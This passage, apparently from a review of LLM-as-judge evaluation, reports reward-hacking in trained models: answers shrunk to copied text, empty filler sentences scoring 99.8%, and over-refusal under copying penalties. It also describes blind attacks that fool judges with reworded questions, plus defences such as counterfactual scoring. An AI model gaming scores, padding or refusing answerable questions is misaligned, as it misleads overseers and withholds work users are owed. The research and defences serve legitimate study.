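Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, studied both selection and training. Their models answered open questions from retrieved passages, a task close to summarisation because the passages have to support the answer. They scored each answer by the share of its sentences that a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified as supported. When they sampled eight answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one, the share of copied text rose for every model and dataset.

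They then trained models on the score with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes it more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but its answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and were mostly copied text.

The table shows results on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions. A sentence counts as empty if MiniCheck would accept it given only the question. The percentage is the share of empty sentences among the supported sentences that the model wrote itself. The last column gives the share of short reference answers that appeared in the responses.

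| Training | Copied words | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Reference answers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Score only | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| Score with a KL penalty | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Score with a copying penalty | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |
| Authored-Sentence Credit | 28.6% | 81 | 10.9% | 0.2% | 44.9% |

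Llama 3.1 8B learned a different shortcut. When trained on the score alone, it most often produced the sentences "A film was made." and "A song was released." It scored 99.8%, but its responses contained only 0.5% of the reference answers. This is the closest that any of these models came to producing a filler phrase like those in Ramprasad and Wallace's tests.

The reason copying pays is simple arithmetic. If $s_a$ is the share of the model's own sentences that pass the check, $s_c$ is the share of copied sentences that pass, and $\rho$ is the proportion of sentences that are copied, the score is

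$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

Before training, 84.7% of Qwen3.5-9B's own sentences on ASQA passed, compared with 95.8% of the copied ones. At these rates, an answer with 40% copied sentences would score about 0.89 and one with 80% about 0.94, even though the model's own writing had not improved.

MiniCheck gives copied sentences higher scores, which is mostly justified. In a separate dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences contained errors, compared with 12.2% of the others. But the score measures only support, so a model can raise it by copying, without learning to paraphrase a source accurately. That may be acceptable where readers want quotations.

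The usual countermeasures mostly replaced one shortcut with another. With a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its original behaviour, copying held steady but refusals more than doubled. Penalising copied words reduced copying sharply, but the model then declined nearly two-thirds of the questions. A stronger KL penalty wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce both the shortcut and the intended improvement.

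Pham and colleagues' remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if the model wrote most of it, the passages support it, and the question alone would not support it. It compares sentences with other sentences, so an empty sentence can't benefit from appearing in a good answer. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, it reduced the error rate of the models' own sentences by a median of 38% and increased the number of supported sentences by 46%. In a human check of answers from Llama 3.1 8B, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

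One limitation is that a close paraphrase counts as the model's own writing. Another is that the trained models refused less often, even when the passages did not contain an answer. The largest model also had only 9 billion parameters.

### Training on factual precision

Long-form writers with no source document have learned a different trick. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on a reward that split each response into claims, checked them against web search results with a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, and calculated

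$$R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{F}{T + 1}$$

where $F$ is the number of supported claims and $T$ the number of all claims. The extra 1 settles the 0/0 problem from the section on disclaimers. A response with no claims scores 0, one with a single correct claim scores 0.5, and one with 20 correct claims scores 0.95.

In the table, the last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's response to the original model's.

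| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per response | Preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as precision raised both scores but made the responses worse, because the model added general statements that were true and irrelevant. In an early experiment, a model was asked who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

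The relevance reward fixed most of this. It used a language model to compare each response with one from the original model, and added a bonus if the new one was better. The problem returned only with a heavy weight on detail. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also covers long-form writing, likewise adds rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for length, to its factuality reward.

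Chen, Kulikov and colleagues warn that training for precision tends to make text shorter and less detailed. The results in the table don't show this, perhaps because the extra 1 in the formula slightly favours longer responses. It did happen at an earlier stage, when they had the model write ten responses to each prompt and trained it on the most precise one. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per response. This stage also taught the model to reason before answering, so selection may not explain the whole drop. Training next on pairs of responses of similar length raised supported claims to 25.7, but GPT-4o then preferred the model's responses only 37.8% of the time.

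There is less direct evidence on summarisers. Pham and colleagues point to earlier summarisation research in which gains in consistency often came from copying. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) used GPT-4o to mark the unsupported words in each summary and trained summarisers to avoid them. All three training methods improved faithfulness, and unlikelihood training, which makes the marked words less probable, worked best. Padding can't cancel out a marked error, as it can when scores are averaged, but a summariser could still avoid marks by leaving things out, which a coverage score or an eligibility check would have to catch.

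Another option is to reward a summary for being useful. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes a summariser that condenses a model's reasoning so that the model can continue solving a problem. The summariser's reward is high when the model continues from the summary much as it would from the full reasoning, so an empty summary should receive a low reward. Training with only a length penalty produced short summaries and much lower accuracy. News summaries have no test of usefulness this convenient, but one might test whether a reader can answer questions using the summary.

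### Rewording the judge's prompt

A prompted judge's score also depends on the wording of its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four rewordings of each judge prompt, then ran all five versions on five models. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

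The judges' scores had a kappa of 0.89 across repeats of the same prompt, but only 0.24 across different wordings. Human annotators given the same reworded instructions reached 0.80. Some of this gap may not reflect a fault in the judges, because some rewordings defined all five points of a scale and others only the two ends, and this form of kappa counts a 4 against a 5 as a complete disagreement.

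The steadiest task was judging whether evidence supports an answer, which is also the task closest to factual consistency. Its kappa averaged 0.69 across the five models, from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi K2.5. Summarisation looked worse in a smaller comparison of GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, where the two models' scores agreed with a kappa of only 0.25, a figure that covers coherence and fluency as well as consistency.

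Rewording the prompt also changed rankings. When Subasic and colleagues ranked four models by the quality of their summaries, positions changed in 40% of the comparisons between prompts, and the top model sometimes changed. Agreement on individual scores didn't reliably predict how stable the rankings were. Judges of correct answers had an above-average kappa of 0.47, but their ranking was the least stable. Judges of open-ended responses had a kappa of only 0.28, yet their ranking never changed on one dialogue dataset. A likely reason is that models with similar scores swap places more easily.

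These results complicate any robustness finding that rests on one prompt, including Ramprasad and Wallace's finding that filler barely affected GPT-4o-mini. Their test compared scores before and after an edit under the same wording, so a prompt that added five points to every score would not affect the comparison. But the wording might also change how the judge responds to the edit. If padding shifted the average score by −4, −1, 0, 2 and 8 points under five equivalent prompts, the mean shift would be 1, but a study using only the last prompt would report serious inflation and one using only the third would report none.

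Nobody seems to have run the filler or disclaimer tests with several prompt wordings, so each result describes a model together with one prompt. The same is true of the invariance and sensitivity figures, S and R, in the section on overstated claims. A better test would run every edit under each wording and report the range of results.

Subasic and colleagues recommend combining prompts by keeping a score only if more than half of them produce it. On three datasets with human ratings, this gave correlations of 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a simple average. But part of the gain probably comes from dropping the hard cases. In tasks with more than two possible scores, about 41% of cases had no majority. When they used the average for cases without a majority, the method beat the simple average on only one of the three datasets.

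### Quoted evidence and separate flags

If the judge must quote the source for every verdict, a script can check that each quotation appears there. For the claim that rust damaged four supports, the judge would have to quote the source sentence that gives the number as two, and a person could see the mismatch in seconds. A disclaimer has no passage to quote, so the script could mark it as having no evidence instead of giving it a high score.

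The evidence for this is encouraging but incomplete. An evidence-first prompt made the judges in Tapwal and colleagues' experiments less likely to echo padding, but Kwon's judge quoted the source almost every time and still missed most of the misleading notes from the real system. A judge can quote a relevant passage and still compare it incorrectly with the claim. For example, it could quote "The bridge may reopen by autumn" from the source as support for "The bridge will reopen by autumn."

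Asking the model to flag problems in one call and give the score in another deals with errors that a judge describes but doesn't penalise. The developer then decides how much each kind of problem should lower the score. In the FBI tests, a separate list of problems could have recorded the mistakes that appeared only in GPT-4 Turbo's explanations. Shah and colleagues' experiment with an added reason suggests that the prompt for this list should name the problems to look for.

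False alarms are the main problem, especially when errors are rare. Suppose 100 of 1,000 summaries contain an error, and the judge flags 60% of those and 20% of the rest. It would flag 60 flawed summaries and 180 accurate ones, so only a quarter of its flags would be right. That is good enough for choosing which summaries a person should read, but not for deducting points automatically.

### Scoring against a wrong reference

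A more unusual check is to score the same text again using a deliberately wrong reference. In *Counterfactual Evaluation for Blind Attack Detection in LLM-based Evaluation Systems*, Liu, Kondo and colleagues (2025) developed this check for question answering, to detect blind attacks. In a blind attack, someone who doesn't know the correct answer submits one written to get the judge to accept it anyway.

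The judge first compares an answer with the true reference, then with an unrelated false one, such as "Penguin" when the question asks for the name of a backing group. A genuine answer should pass only the first comparison. Software flags any answer that passes both, because the verdict evidently didn't depend on the reference.

Liu and colleagues tested 600 questions, each with a correct answer, a wrong answer and an attack. The attack only reworded the question, for example "In which city were the 2002 Winter Olympics held?"

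| Judge | Attacks accepted by the ordinary check | Overall accuracy with both checks |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.8% | 96.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 80.2% | 89.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 61.8% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.2% | 40.0% |

The stronger judges lost very few correct answers to the extra check. But the ordinary prompt told the judge to accept an answer that "aligns with the question", which a reworded question does, and the second prompt repeated this instruction and mentioned paraphrases explicitly. The test therefore shows that strong models can recognise reworded questions when the prompt describes them, but it is weaker evidence about attacks the prompt doesn't describe.

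The idea could carry over to summaries by replacing the source document with an unrelated one. "This summary may contain mistakes, and other readings of the events are possible" contains nothing about Dunsley, so an article about petrol prices gives a judge exactly as much reason to accept or reject it as the council report does. Its score should hardly change. A real summary should score far lower against the wrong source, as in these invented figures:

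| Text | Score with its own source | Score with an unrelated source |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected Dunsley summary | 95 | 5 |
| Flawed Dunsley summary | 70 | 5 |
| Disclaimer | 70 | 70 |

Liu and colleagues tested only question answering, so this transfer is an inference. The closest test is probably Authored-Sentence Credit's rule against empty sentences, which checks a sentence against the question instead of the passages. When Pham and colleagues removed that rule, the average share of empty sentences across five datasets rose from 13.3% to 19.1%.

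For padded summaries, the check would have to work sentence by sentence. An accepted filler sentence raises the flawed Dunsley summary's average from 0.5 to 0.67. Against an unrelated source, only the filler passes, so the average is 0.33. Subtracting the second average from the first gives 0.33, which penalizes the summary for its padding. Removing any sentence that passes against the unrelated source restores the original 0.5.

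The check would also miss errors such as a wrong number or a missing "may", because text with these errors would still score much lower against an unrelated source, as normal content does. It could wrongly flag a good summary of the 2011 article, because a judge that relies on memory might accept "The world's population has reached 7 billion" whatever the source. Using several unrelated sources would reduce accidental matches but would not solve this problem.

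### The dispute over validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers have adopted model judges before establishing what the scores mean. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results, and valid if those results reflect what it is meant to measure. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high is reliable but not valid.

Researchers usually validate a judge by correlating its scores with human ratings, but Chehbouni and colleagues question the ratings as well as the judges. Their main example is SummEval, the dataset behind many of the published correlations. Its annotators rated five summaries side by side from 1 to 5. Later studies had judges rate summaries one at a time or in pairs, on scales that ran from 1 to 3 or from 1 to 100, sometimes with a different definition of the criterion or none at all. Changing the scale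 has little effect on a rank correlation, but changing the definition is more serious because the people and the judge may then be rating different qualities.

They also object that judges apply their own interpretation of a criterion, and that studies of judges' explanations rarely test whether the explanations are faithful. That objection applies directly to evidence requirements and flags. Using judges to train models creates a further risk, because a model can learn the preferences of the judge that later evaluates it. Pham and colleagues and Chen, Kulikov and colleagues both reduced this risk by using different models for the reward and the evaluation.

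The main argument for judges is that they cost less than people. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues quote an estimate of $4 for a person to check one long response. At that price, checking 500 summaries for a leaderboard would cost $2,000, which many organisations could afford. Checking the roughly 29,500 answers scored in one of Pham and colleagues' training runs would cost about $118,000, and people could not return the scores fast enough anyway. Human checking is therefore realistic for some rankings but not for training. The practical choice for training is between a prompted judge and a specialised metric, and filler affects the specialised metrics more.

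The two positions are closer than the title of the 2025 paper suggests. Chehbouni and colleagues call the enthusiasm for judges premature, but they also describe judges as valuable "when properly implemented". The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. A good correlation on SummEval is enough to start using a judge if it is presumed acceptable until someone finds a fault, but if it is presumed invalid, the developer has to test it first for the intended use.

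The stricter view fits the evidence better, at least for selection and training. GPT-5's correlation of 0.47 may be adequate for ranking models, but using the same scores for selection recovered only 21% of the possible gain. MiniCheck's bias toward copied sentences does little harm when it scores ordinary answers, but it ruined the answers of a model trained on MiniCheck's scores. A single validation against human labels would not have revealed either problem.

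### What LLJ Cards asks users to report

In *LLJ Cards* (LLJ stands for "LLM as judge"), Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026) turn this view into a reporting standard with 45 questions on five cards. Summarisation is one of its three main examples.

| Card | Some of what to report |
|---|---|
| Context | The application and its risks, where the texts came from, who will use the results |
| Evaluation criteria | How the user defined and validated each criterion, and what it misses |
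| Prototyping | The models, prompts and settings tried, any hard cases in the test set, tests of validity and reliability, when tuning stopped |
| Pipeline | Model version and date of access, settings, the full final prompt, cost, how software computes the score |
| Evaluation | Metrics and baselines, results broken down by group, limitations, the harm that wrong scores could do |

The prototyping card addresses the prompt lottery most directly. A developer who tried six prompts and kept the one with the best correlation should report all six, since that prompt may have done best partly by luck. Chehbouni and colleagues also suggest deciding early what a judge must never do and testing for it. For example, a consistency judge might be required never to score a disclaimer above a correct summary.

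The cards record the date of access because companies can update or withdraw commercial models without notice, and an earlier validation may then no longer apply. The cards come from a review of the literature, and it is still unknown whether filling them in makes a judge more accurate. Forty-five questions is a lot for a small team, but a team that has tested its judge properly should already have most of the answers.
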